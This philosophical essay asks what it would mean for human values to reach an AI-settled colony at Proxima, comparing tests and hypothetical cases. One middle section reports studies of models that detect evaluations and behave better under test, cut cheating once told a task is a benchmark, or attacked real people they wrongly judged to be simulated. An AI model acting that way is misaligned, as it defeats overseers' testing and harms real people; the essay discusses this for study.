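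We could instead let each generation judge only the next. Some people who reject replacement by AI would accept very gradual change if every generation approved of the one that followed. This test is much easier to pass, because few parents would call their children a failure of civilisation. But as with Parfit's chains, a long series of small, approved steps can lead anywhere, including to things that everyone at the start would have found appalling.

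A panel could at least test how strict it is before judging the settlers. It could read descriptions of fifty real human societies with the names removed, including its own country 200 years ago. If it rejected thirty of them, a rejection of Proxima would mean little, because the panel would have rejected most of the human societies too. A rejection would count against the settlers if the panel had rejected only two of the fifty.

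### Approval by design

The settlers are far too lenient to judge their own civilisation, even if their ancestors are too strict. If asked whether they are glad to exist as they are, they might all say yes because their designers made sure they would. If they would say yes whether their civilisation was wonderful or dreadful, the answer is no evidence either way. A "no" would be much more informative, since it would mean that something had gone wrong with the settlement or the design.

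Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether successors would want to exist. They point out that humans don't choose to be born either, and that evolution has prepared and motivated us to get on with life anyway. They are right, so our approval of ourselves isn't impartial evidence that we are good. That doesn't make the settlers' approval of themselves worth more. The settlers' opinion of their own lives matters a great deal for how others should treat them, but only humans should vote on whether humans endorse them.

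The settlers, or whoever built them, could also manufacture the humans' approval. Christiano worries that companies will be able to optimise AIs to seem sympathetic. We could end up with the automated PepsiCo, but it would be better than people at seeming human, and anyone who doubted it would seem cruel.

A panel's approval is weaker evidence that a colony is good if bad colonies can charm the panel. Suppose an inspector initially thinks a colony is equally likely to be good or bad, and the panel would approve of a good colony 90% of the time. If it would approve of a bad one 10% of the time, its approval raises the chance that the colony is good to 90%. If it would approve of a bad one 80% of the time, the chance rises only to 53%. Approval is therefore weakest as evidence about the most persuasive successors, who may well be the most intelligent.

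As simple precautions, the judges can write down what they would reject before they learn anything about the settlers, and people with no stake in the launch can prepare the descriptions. Neither helps much if the judges grew up with AI tutors and companions from the company that designed the settlers. Choosing judges from an earlier generation would reduce that influence, but the earlier the generation, the more the panel will resemble the minister from Massachusetts.

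## What could be observed, and when

Any panel of judges needs evidence about the settlers, and most of it gets harder to collect once the ship has left. Before launch, people can question a payload for years, copy it and read its memory. After it lands at Proxima, they can learn about it only from radio signals, which take at least 4.2 years to reach Earth.

### Before launch

The builders, governments, rivals or anyone else with access to the payload could examine it and get results immediately. If the payload is a mind, they could study what it says, what it chooses and how it works internally.

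Asking a mind about its values takes little effort, and the mind may mention some that nobody thought to test for. But it can lie, it may know its own values no better than people know theirs, and it may mean something unexpected by a word like "fairness".

Choices are harder to fake, especially when they require a sacrifice, but a single choice fits many values. A settler who shares energy with a neighbour might be generous or might want a favour later. Choices also reveal little about how a mind would act in situations it hasn't faced, such as whether it would misuse a star if it controlled one.

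To study an AI's internal workings, researchers record the numbers inside it as it runs and train a simple program, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as which option the AI will pick. This might expose a lie that doesn't show in the AI's words or actions. But a probe detects only what someone trained it to detect, and an AI can represent an idea without caring about it, as the paperclip maximiser might with kindness. Carlsmith notes that researchers often find concepts inside AIs that humans can understand, but he warns of serious selection effects, since people mostly find what they know how to look for.

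#### What measurements of current AIs have found

Tests of today's language models give some idea of how well these methods work. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from American and Chinese companies. Each model answered a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. It then chose between courses of action, each expressing one of Schwartz's ten values, in situations drawn from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Forty-seven adults born in the United States answered the same questionnaire and about 110 of the choice questions.

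The models' stated values were a poor guide to their choices. The correlation between the two was 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, so a model's stated values accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how often it acted on each value. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists several earlier studies that found similar gaps. But people did little better, at 0.41, so an inspector who failed settlers for not acting on their stated values would have to fail most people too.

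The questionnaire was also more sensitive to wording. Across five versions of the instructions, its scores varied by 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for the choices. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), models answered more consistently about tradition than about benevolence or security when the wording changed.

The models' average value profile was very close to that of the 47 Americans, with a correlation of 0.91 for stated values and 0.99 for choices. Some pairs of people had nearly identical profiles, while others had nearly opposite ones, with a correlation of −0.79. The choices of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.99. A starship with a thousand such models on board might therefore carry only the values of an average American, without the disagreements that make up much of human culture. The match between models and people may also look closer than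 it is. Language models wrote the options, and if the ones that expressed a love of power sounded like bad advice, people and models would both have avoided them for that reason.

How closely a model's stated values match its choices can depend heavily on which answers it is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with how they ranked them through choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When one large model had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7. But when models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, many hardly ever took a side, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A model whose choices don't match its stated values may therefore have had no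 settled preference until it was forced to choose, rather than being hypocritical.

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, compared all three kinds of evidence, using 5,144 situations and 35 set-ups of openly available models. Only 17 set-ups gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices, and in 10 of those, the option a model rated higher reliably predicted which one it later chose. In one situation, a model gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but picked a different response in all eight comparisons. When it could write its own answer, it wrote about legal options, safety and regaining control. Changing the order of the options shifted choices in all 18 set-ups where the researchers could test this properly. Internal states showed a decision more clearly after the model had made it than before, which limits their use to an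 inspector trying to predict what a mind will do.

Someone who prefers an outcome should also still prefer it when it gets better. It would be odd to choose cleaning up a river over a concert, but choose the concert if the river would be cleaned more thoroughly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare each version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the outcome as the outcome improved.

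| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

This standard is strict because one small dip counts as a failure. However, a model that always chose the alternative would pass. Time to reason helped models of every size, but the largest model was not the most consistent.

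Inconsistency like this limits how precise a content test can be. Suppose rewording the questions moves each of a mind's answers by 0.3 of the human standard deviation. Over *k* questions, the mind would seem to move a distance of 0.3√*k*, which is about a fifth of the typical distance between two random people, √(2*k*). An inspector therefore could not detect a real change half that size without asking the questions in many different ways.

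#### Minds that suspect a test

More careful questioning won't help much if the mind behaves differently because it thinks someone is testing it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, also gives this figure.

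This weakens a test before launch. Suppose a mind misbehaves in 2% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 trials, only the other 40 can reveal the misbehavior, and there is a 45% chance that it behaves well in all 40. If it suspected nothing in any of the 1,000 trials, the chance that it behaved well in all of them would be less than one in 500 million.

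The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is a mind like this. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, or without acting any differently. Readings of the model's internal state can help distinguish these cases. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic reported that such readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. But cheema complains that the company said little about how those choices would have differed without that awareness.

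Other evidence suggests that a model's performance on a test depends on what it thinks the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, though most people would fear the opposite. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong.

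A small experiment with a different company's models fits this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying the task was part of a benchmark that measures how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

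A starship's inspectors would find it hard to hide the purpose of their tests from a mind that knows it may soon receive a star system. It could guess that people want to know whether it will use the power well. The inspectors could try to make the tests indistinguishable from real life. This is feasible for an AI that writes software, because its developers have records of real work to copy, but nobody has records of running a star system.

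Minds can also make the opposite mistake and take real life for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which a model in a security test tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In reconstructions, the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people affected were simulated. It also often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Settlers that had spent their whole lives in simulations might land at Proxima and conclude that they were in another one. This would be alarming if they thought that nobody they met was real, though it would be reassuring if they behaved best under observation.

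Good behaviour in tests is still some evidence of how an AI will behave elsewhere. Carlsmith argues that anyone who treats AI misbehaviour as evidence that AIs are hard to make safe should also take into account their good behaviour in unfamiliar situations. But he thinks that the less human an AI's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how it will behave in new situations. An image classifier can be reliable enough for everyday use and still misread a doctored picture that would not fool a human.

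### In transit

If the payload is switched off for the journey, observers could check only whether the hardware still works. The best evidence would come from an identical copy on Earth, which people could keep testing throughout the flight. Since the travelling mind isn't learning anything, whatever they found out about the copy's values at launch would be true of the traveller too.

But people would have to warn the ship in time, and the ship would have to obey. A signal sent *t* years after launch catches a ship moving at speed *v* after *t*/(1 − *v*/*c*) years, and any reply reaches Earth after

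*t*(1 + *v*/*c*)/(1 − *v*/*c*)

years, both counted from launch. At 10% of light speed, a question sent in year 10 reaches the ship a little after year 11, and the answer arrives a little after year 12. At 90%, a question sent after one month takes nine months to catch up, and the answer arrives 19 months after launch.

The formula for the warning time before an attack also gives the latest time to send a message that will reach a ship in flight. For a trip to Proxima, that is less than six months after launch at 90% of light speed, and about 38 years after launch at 10%. If someone found a dangerous flaw in the copy after 20 years of testing, they could still warn the slower ship, but the faster one would have landed 15 years earlier.

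### At arrival

On arrival, only the settlers and whatever came with them could look closely. The senders might put an independent inspector on board, perhaps an AI from a different company, but they would have to use launch tests to decide whether to trust it too. News of the landing reaches Earth *d*/*v* + *d*/*c* years after launch, where *d* is the distance to the star.

| Destination | Distance (light-years) | News of landing, ship at 10% of light speed | News of landing, ship at 90% | Question and answer |
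|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima | 4.2 | 46 years | 9 years | 8.4 years |
| A star 100 light-years away | 100 | 1,100 years | 211 years | 200 years |
| Centre of the galaxy | 26,000 | 286,000 years | 55,000 years | 52,000 years |
| Far edge of the galaxy | 76,000 | 836,000 years | 160,000 years | 152,000 years |

For the more distant stars, whoever receives the news may have little in common with the people who launched the ship.

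Astronomers on Earth could independently check for some signs of settlement. If the settlers built enough solar collectors, their star would dim and the collectors would glow with waste heat, which would be hard to fake. But astronomers could learn little about the settlers' values from the glow, because a swarm of computers running concert halls would look much the same as one running paperclip factories.

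After arrival, the mind makes choices for the first time with a whole star system at stake and nobody nearby to stop it. Those choices should eventually reveal a lot about its values, but the earliest ones may not. Almost any mind, whatever it valued, would begin by mining an asteroid, building power stations and making spare parts. The maximiser and a crew of kind settlers could look alike for decades, until they had more energy than they needed to survive and had to decide what to do with it.

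### Long afterwards

By then the settlers may be changing faster than Earth can respond. The fast digital society's values move one unit a year in a random walk. If it sends a report and Earth replies at once, the reply arrives 8.4 years after the report left, and the settlers' values have typically moved another 2.9 units. Settlers at the galaxy's centre whose values drifted only one unit a century would move about 23 units during the 52,000-year wait for a reply. Earth would also change during that wait, which spans some 2,000 human generations.

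Regular checks would therefore have to happen locally. Forethought suggests that less experienced AIs, which have had less opportunity to drift, could frequently test AIs that have been working for a long time. They might not understand every decision well enough to judge it, but they could stop a catastrophic one. Tools that read minds directly could also check for doubts about the founding principles. For tasks that don't need long memory, the settlers could repeatedly reset an AI to a state that had already passed its tests.

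These checks are useful only while somebody can act on a bad result. One of Forethought's examples of lock-in is independent groups sending waves of colonists in different directions, after which nobody can ever coordinate them again. People on Earth could then keep receiving reports for a million years without being able to correct anything they disliked.

### What could decide each test

For a content test, examining the payload at launch would give the most evidence, because inspectors could use all three kinds and repeat their questions as often as they liked. But the settlers' behavior once they have energy to spare would be more convincing. Internal workings offer the best hope of distinguishing someone who values music for its own sake from someone who plays it to please the inspector. No observation could show how close a match must be, or what the senders meant in a case they had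 never considered.

Before launch, an inspector could find out whether a mind responds to arguments and lets others disagree, but not how it will reflect over centuries. A reflection test therefore needs a long record of what changed and why, ideally with stored copies of the mind that can go through the same arguments again. An inspector could then check the record for signs that separate drift from learning, and might be able to tell from the settlers' internal workings whether their stated reasons were the ones that moved them. If idealised values depend on how someone does the idealising, there is no single endpoint to compare the settlers with, however good the record is.

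Establishing cultural descent requires much less evidence about minds. Launch records can show whether the payload came from Earth, and later generations leave traces of their descent in their languages, designs and archives. Scholars of medieval manuscripts can often tell which scribe copied from which by looking for shared mistakes, and an inspector could do the same with the settlers' software. Settlers who knew about this could forge the evidence, but only with a lot of work. An inspector couldn't discover how much a colony must have inherited to count as an heir.

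An endorsement test also requires evidence about the judges, which an ordinary survey could provide. The judges can approve only a prediction before launch, but afterwards they can approve a report, which will be at least 4.2 years out of date and probably written by the settlers or by machines that travelled with them. If the test requires the launch generation's verdict on a colony 500 years old, the members of that generation will be dead or changed, unless someone has stored copies of their minds. The judges may also care most about something that nobody knows how to observe, such as whether the settlers are conscious. Settlers who learned to speak from human writing could describe joy and grief fluently whether or not they felt anything.

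## Comparing the four tests on the six cases

An inspector who knew everything about a settlement, including whether the settlers feel joy and grief, couldn't tell from those facts alone whether human values had arrived. A colleague with the same facts could reach the opposite verdict by using a different test, or the same test with a different threshold. The six cases show how much the verdict depends on this choice, since we stipulate the facts in each one.

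### The verdicts

Let the senders be a random thousand of the people now alive, and let "values" mean their actual values at launch. A case passes each test if it meets these conditions:

- Content. Those at the star care, for its own sake, about everything on the senders' list: friendship, music, knowledge, the safety of children and the birth of new generations. Their values are also typically no further from a sender's than two senders' values are from each other.
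- Reflection. They started from values that some humans have held, and they change them for reasons that many humans would find at least tempting. Dissenters can speak, and no question is closed for good.
- Descent. An unbroken chain of teaching, copying or design leads back to human culture.
- Endorsement. After hearing a full and truthful account of the settlement and its history, most of the senders would rather have it there than leave the star system empty.

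A question mark means that a reasonable person could dispute the verdict.

| Case | Content | Reflection | Descent | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The library | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass? |
| The fixed charter | Pass? | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The revisers | Fail? | Pass | Pass | Unclear |
| The orphans | Unclear | Pass? | Pass? | Pass? |
| The maximiser | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The strangers | Pass | Unclear | Fail | Pass |

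No case certainly passes all four tests, and none fails all four. Every entry in the endorsement column is a guess, because nobody has asked such a panel.

The fixed charter passes the content test only if its writers remembered to include everything on the list. If they forgot music, the settlers could run a just and prosperous star system for a billion years without it.

The revisers' result on content may depend on one item. If they have concluded that it is always wrong to create a being that can suffer, they fail because the list includes new generations. Without that item they might well pass, since they could still love music and each other. Some humans already agree with them. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss philosophers who think humanity should end itself because suffering outweighs whatever is good in life. If all the senders thought this, the list would never have included new generations.

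The senders might still endorse the revisers while rejecting their conclusion, because people can reject a conclusion without wishing that those who hold it didn't exist. Most people would reject celibacy as a rule for everybody, but few would want every monastery to be empty. However, the revisers might have reached a different conclusion that would frighten the panel much more.

The orphans are the hardest to judge on content. They have human bodies, so they will probably love their children and enjoy company, but nobody has ever raised a whole generation without human culture. One reason for optimism is that when schools in Nicaragua brought deaf children together in the late 1970s and the 1980s, the children invented a sign language that no adult had taught them. Perhaps the orphans would invent music and stories as readily.

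The orphans get a question mark on reflection because the case leaves out how they treat dissenters. They get another on descent because they pass only if the design of the machines that raised them counts as a link. Their result on endorsement depends on when the panel meets. A panel that met before launch might refuse to let machines raise children. But once the orphans had grown up and built a society, few people would say it would have been better if they had never lived.

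The strangers share our values now, but we don't know how they revise them. They should pass the reflection test if they also share our standards for revising values. Otherwise, their values may later diverge from ours.

The library might win the panel's approval because it harms nobody. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that what humans knew could be a gift to any aliens who arrived after us, and the panel might like that idea even though nobody ever opens this library. They also stretch the idea of a successor to include a superintelligence that wiped out humanity, which they say could still be called a "super-successor" because humans had created and educated it. The maximiser passes the descent test on the same grounds, which is a good reason to require more than descent.

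### Which cases separate the tests

The strangers' case separates content from descent, because they have all our values but got none of them from us. Someone who would be just as happy with the strangers as with human settlers doesn't care about descent for its own sake.

The content and reflection tests give different results for the revisers, who kept a human way of thinking but lost some of what humans now believe. The settlers under the fixed charter did the reverse. A sender choosing between these outcomes must decide whether to trust today's conclusions or the method that produced them.

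The maximiser separates descent from everything else, because descent is the only test it passes.

The content and endorsement tests are the hardest pair to separate. Their columns agree wherever neither verdict has a question mark. This isn't surprising, since judges mostly approve of those who care about the same things they do. The library is the most likely exception, because people can be glad that an archive exists without thinking it cares about anything.

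### From loose to strict

All these verdicts depend on the thresholds. The next table shows which cases pass each test at its loosest and strictest plausible thresholds.

| Test | Loosest version | Who passes | Strictest version | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Any position on a few broad dimensions of value | All but the library | An exact match in how they rank every outcome | The strangers |
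| Reflection | Behaviour changes with experience | All but the library | A human brain in a human society | Nobody |
| Descent | Somebody on Earth built or sent it | All but the strangers | Each generation keeps at least 99.93% of the last one's commitments | The fixed charter |
| Endorsement | The settlers approve of themselves | All but the library, and perhaps the revisers | Every human who ever lived would approve | Nobody |

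The revisers might not approve of themselves. If creating a being that can suffer is always wrong, and the revisers can suffer, then their builders did wrong by creating them.

With the loosest thresholds, the maximiser passes all four tests. It can truthfully say that it values achievement and security, it learns better ways to bend wire, humans built it, and it would choose to exist because its existence means more paperclips. A company that could set the thresholds could therefore certify a dangerous payload without falsifying any evidence.

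The strictest versions of the four tests instead exclude too much. Two of them rule out all six cases. The strangers pass the strictest content test, but only by a coincidence that no sender could arrange, and the settlers under the fixed charter pass the strictest descent test only because they never change. Even the senders' own grandchildren would fail three of the four. They would pass the reflection test, since they would have human brains and live in a human society.

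Between these extremes, small changes to a threshold can have a large effect. If a colony's values drift in a random walk at one unit a century, doubling the permitted difference quadruples the time the colony can be expected to pass. It will typically exceed a limit of one unit after a century, two after 400 years and ten after 10,000 years. Endorsement gets much harder to win as the required share of votes approaches 100%. If each of a thousand judges had an independent 99% chance of approving, a majority would be practically certain, but the chance of a unanimous vote would be about one in 23,000.

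Each test still has a usable version between its strictest and loosest. For content, reflection and endorsement, that version is somewhere near the thresholds in the table of verdicts. For descent, the table uses the loosest version. A middle version would require a community to know what its human teachers cared about and why, and to give those reasons some weight. The revisers would pass and the settlers under the fixed charter probably would, while the library, the orphans, the maximiser and the strangers would fail. This version is much more informative, though that is because it includes some of what the content and reflection tests measure.

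No fact about Proxima can show where in the middle a threshold should be, so somebody has to choose. The senders are the obvious people to do it, since the test is supposed to track something they care about, but a sender who has already built a ship will be tempted to choose a threshold that it meets. It would be safer for people with no stake in the launch to set the thresholds before anyone tests the payload, and to try them first on the senders' grandchildren and on some real human societies. If the public can't agree on one threshold, the inspector could report the loosest one that the settlers fail and the strictest one that they pass.

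### Combining the tests

Requiring settlers to pass two tests instead of one can only make passing harder, so it can fix a test that is too loose but not one that is too strict. Requiring any one of the four tests would let all six cases succeed, while requiring all four would rule out every case except the orphans.

Under the test of descent plus broad content, settlers pass if they descend from human culture and their values fall somewhere in the human range on broad dimensions, such as tradition against novelty. This excludes the library and the strangers but allows for change, since the revisers could pass as well as the settlers under the fixed charter. The test suits senders who think of settlers as family and expect them to be different. Its weakness is that the maximiser could also pass, because humans built it and it can answer a broad questionnaire as a person might, and a colony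 of slave-owners would pass too. Requiring settlers to hold these values for their own sake would exclude the maximiser but not the slave-owners, and the inspector would have to tell a mind's ends from its means.

Under *reflection above a floor*, settlers may reach any conclusion, provided they never do certain things, such as enslaving or torturing other minds. This guards against careful thought that leads to monstrous acts. People also agree more about what to forbid than about what to aim for.

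The revisers are still a problem for this combination. If the floor includes a ban on ending human-style reproduction, they fail because of conclusions they reached through honest thought. Without that ban, they pass, and the senders' project may end with a few immortals and no children. The floor is also a small fixed charter, and its writers might be wrong. The government of Massachusetts banned the celebration of Christmas in 1659, and might well have put that ban in a charter of its own. If a floor has ten prohibitions and each has an independent 3% chance of being a mistake, there is about a 26% chance that at least one is, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

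Under *descent plus endorsement*, settlers pass if they are our heirs and we approve of them. The test excludes the strangers, who aren't heirs, and the maximiser, whom hardly anyone would approve of. But the library may pass, in which case launching a hard drive would be enough to meet the standard.

Requiring that someone live at the star solves this problem, but the fixed charter still poses a difficulty. People today would probably approve of settlers who follow what they wrote down, so the easiest way to pass would be to copy current opinions as faithfully as possible, including the mistaken ones.

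Reflection above a short floor looks best for senders who suspect they are wrong about something important. Descent plus endorsement better suits those who mainly want heirs they can be proud of. Neither combination can satisfy both groups, because the groups want human values to arrive for different reasons.

### Why should the values be ours?

It isn't obvious why anyone on Earth should mind if the strangers reached Proxima before us. Extinction raises a similar puzzle. As Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, many of them horribly. If humanity continues, others will survive them. Philosophers disagree about why that matters so much, and their answers support different tests.

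#### The good, whoever has it

Perhaps what matters is that there are good lives, no matter whose they are. On this view, a happy stranger at Proxima is worth as much as a happy human. The view supports a content test, but one that compares the settlers' values with what is actually good rather than with what the senders like.

It also gives history no importance of its own. Knutzen (2023) notes in *Unfinished Business* that if all we want is as much well-being as possible, we should prefer a universe with one generation to a universe with a trillion whenever the single generation has more well-being in total. For a sender with this view, the value of a launch depends on what would happen without it. If the strangers were going to settle Proxima in a million years anyway and would live equally well, a human colony would add only the well-being from the million years before they arrived.

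#### What already exists

Many people wouldn't swap something they treasure for something better. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when we could replace it with something of greater value. You might value your grandmother's chipped teapot as the particular teapot it is, or for its connection to you, and a finer teapot from a shop wouldn't be that teapot or have that connection. Cohen also thinks we should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three ways to justify this bias and finds problems with two of them.

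Cohen's bias supports a fairly demanding descent test, which an unbroken chain of descent fails if everything anyone treasured has disappeared along the way. But the bias is towards preserving things that already exist, and strangers who settle an empty star system don't destroy any of those. If humanity is safe at home, Cohen's argument gives us a reason to resist replacement on Earth but hardly any reason to object to the strangers at Proxima.

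#### What we are doing now

In *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we do today depends on there being people after us. He asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after your death. A cancer researcher in this position might well lose interest in the work, although the same researcher is happy to work today on cures that may arrive long after they die.

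Scheffler uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* to check whether this is only because everyone the researcher loves would die in the collision. In the novel, humans have become infertile. Nobody has to die early, but most people sink into apathy as they realise that they are the last generation. Scheffler finds this believable and concludes that, in some ways, the arrival of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival.

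One objection is that the last generation would be upset for selfish reasons, since no one would look after them in old age. Scheffler replies that they wouldn't face the end calmly even if well-programmed robots took care of them. He also doubts that it would help to take a drug that made everyone falsely believe humanity would continue. Similarly, an easy test might make a sender feel better about whether human values will reach Proxima, but the sender wants the values to arrive.

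Scheffler asks in a footnote whether it would be enough if new, nonhuman people appeared just as we died out. He thinks they might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours. But he doubts they would seem as good to us as human survival, even though he expects future humans to have some values we wouldn't welcome. We want what he calls a personalized relation to the future, so that it feels more like a party we had to leave early than a gathering of strangers.

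Scheffler's argument therefore supports descent combined with some shared content. It also explains why even an exact match in values can leave something out. The strangers might care about curing disease as much as we do, but they would have no use for a cure for human cancer. But the researcher needs patients in the next century or two, and whether anyone lives at Proxima in a million years makes little difference to the work.

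#### Humanity for its own sake

Johann Frick thinks that humanity is valuable for its own sake, because of its capacities for language, reason, art and science, its sensitivity to moral reasons and its sense of history. He wants it to flourish, not just survive. Its sensitivity to moral reasons suggests a reflection test, and its sense of history a descent test. The orphans would have too little sense of history, much like the generations in Frick's example who start from scratch.

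But valuing something doesn't commit us to wanting more of it. Finneron-Burns illustrates Frick's point with the Great Sphinx, which we can value and protect without wanting another one. She adds that humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace old ones. Even so, someone who loves a forest need not want a second one. Similarly, a second human civilisation at Proxima isn't necessary if the first is flourishing, though it would matter much more as insurance against losing the first.

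#### Unfinished work

Knutzen gives another reason, developed from a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Humanity has started some long projects, and it would be a shame if it ended before finishing them. The main example is science, which aims at a systematic understanding of nature. He compares it to a relay race lasting many lifetimes, in which the early runners never see the finish but still win if their team does.

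This reason applies only to projects with a goal. Art has no point at which it is complete, so we can only keep making it. Justice has goals, but Knutzen thinks they don't give us a reason to keep humanity going. Making sure nobody goes hungry matters a great deal if there are people, but it isn't a reason for there to be people, whereas finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be.

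Knutzen contrasts this with Scheffler's view, which emphasizes preserving what we value. If preservation were all that mattered, a culture that never developed further would be good enough. Knutzen's argument supports a version of the descent test in which the settlers have to carry our work forward. The revisers do this in ethics as well as science. The settlers under the fixed charter never revise their values, but they keep learning about the world, so they could do it in physics.

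The strangers are a hard case for Knutzen. They may already have finished physics, and if they sent us the answers, it is hard to say whether we would have completed our project or been beaten by another team. If they instead found an archive like the library and used our results to solve a problem that neither species could have solved alone, they would look much more like teammates, even though they didn't descend from us.

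Knutzen accepts that his reason for preventing extinction would no longer apply if humanity ever finished all its worthwhile projects. He also relies on the idea that humanity's history can be meaningful as a whole. Masny (2025) objects in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* that if this kind of meaning works in the same way as meaning in one person's life, it gives us reasons to prevent extinction that are quite different from Knutzen's.

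A thriving civilisation on Earth could meet most of what Cohen, Scheffler and Frick ask for, even if nothing human ever reached another star. Knutzen's reason is more likely to require interstellar travel, because we might be unable to learn some things without leaving Earth. On the impersonal view, we have the most to gain from settling the galaxy, but it also matters least whether the settlers' values are ours.

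### If there are objective moral truths

Some philosophers, called moral realists, think that moral truths don't depend on what anyone believes, much as 17 is prime whatever anyone thinks. If they are right, the best settlers would be those who discovered these truths and acted on them, and our opinions would have no more authority than the strangers'.

The strangers might then do as well as our descendants, but sharing our exact values would give them no advantage. If we are wrong about how to treat animals, the strangers are wrong in the same way. The revisers might do better than both us and the strangers, since 10,000 years of reflection would have given them a chance to correct such mistakes.

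Moral realism also changes what an inspector should look for. Forethought distinguishes two ways of wanting to do what is best. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she believes it is the best thing she can do. If she would switch to something else on learning that it was better, she is motivated by goodness itself. If she would carry on regardless, she is motivated by helping the poor, which she happens to think is best. The settlers under the fixed charter are like the Alice who would carry on. A realist should prefer settlers who would change course, even if humans were too biased to be convinced by the argument for doing so. The test would still be about reflection, but the reflection would no longer need to be human-style.

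Learning the moral truth also might not change what settlers want. Internalists hold that if you really believe stealing is wrong, you will be at least somewhat reluctant to steal. Externalists think you could believe it and feel no reluctance at all. Forethought sees problems whichever view is right. If externalism is right, a whole civilisation could learn the moral truth and ignore it. If internalism is right, people might avoid learning truths that would make them want to give up things they enjoy.

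The maximiser may understand our ethics perfectly and still ignore it. An externalist can say that it knows what is right and doesn't care. An internalist would have to say that it knows only what humans call right, as an atheist might know what the church calls a sin. On either view, a test of moral knowledge would be useless as a safety check, because the maximiser would pass it.

Realism also doesn't guarantee that different minds will find the same moral truths. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's observation that reality "hits back" when you have a wrong belief, but not when you have a wrong goal. A civilisation with false beliefs about orbits will miss its target planet, but one that cares only about paperclips can build excellent spaceships. So we should expect aliens who reach another star to share much of our physics. A realist who expects them to also share our ethics needs to explain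 what would correct their moral mistakes.

Suppose a star system is worth 1 if our descendants hold it. An ordinary alien civilization's star system is also worth 1 if all reasoning beings converge on the same values, but 0.1 if they don't. A sender who thinks convergence is 25% likely should then value the aliens' star system at about 0.33, so leaving it to them would lose two-thirds of the value. The loss falls below a tenth only if the sender is almost 90% confident of convergence. These numbers are made up, but they suggest that merely suspecting morality is objective isn't enough to make a sender indifferent to who gets the star.

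If the truth about what is valuable turned out to be strange, senders might have to choose between it and the values they already had. Bentham's Bulldog thinks we should go with what is objectively valuable. On many philosophical views, we would want this if we were wiser, and only a narrow range of views hold that objective values exist but we needn't pursue them. If there are no objective values, the conflict doesn't arise, and reflective AIs would develop an improved version of human values.

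This reply works only if the truth is impartial between us and everyone else. But it could be objectively true that parents should put their own children first, or that Cohen is right and we should keep what we have. A moral realist can also hold that history itself makes the world better. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who judge actions only by their results can explain many of Cohen's examples by treating a thing's historical significance as part of what makes it valuable for its own sake. If that is right, human descendants at Proxima could be objectively better than strangers with the same lives and values, because of the history that led to them.
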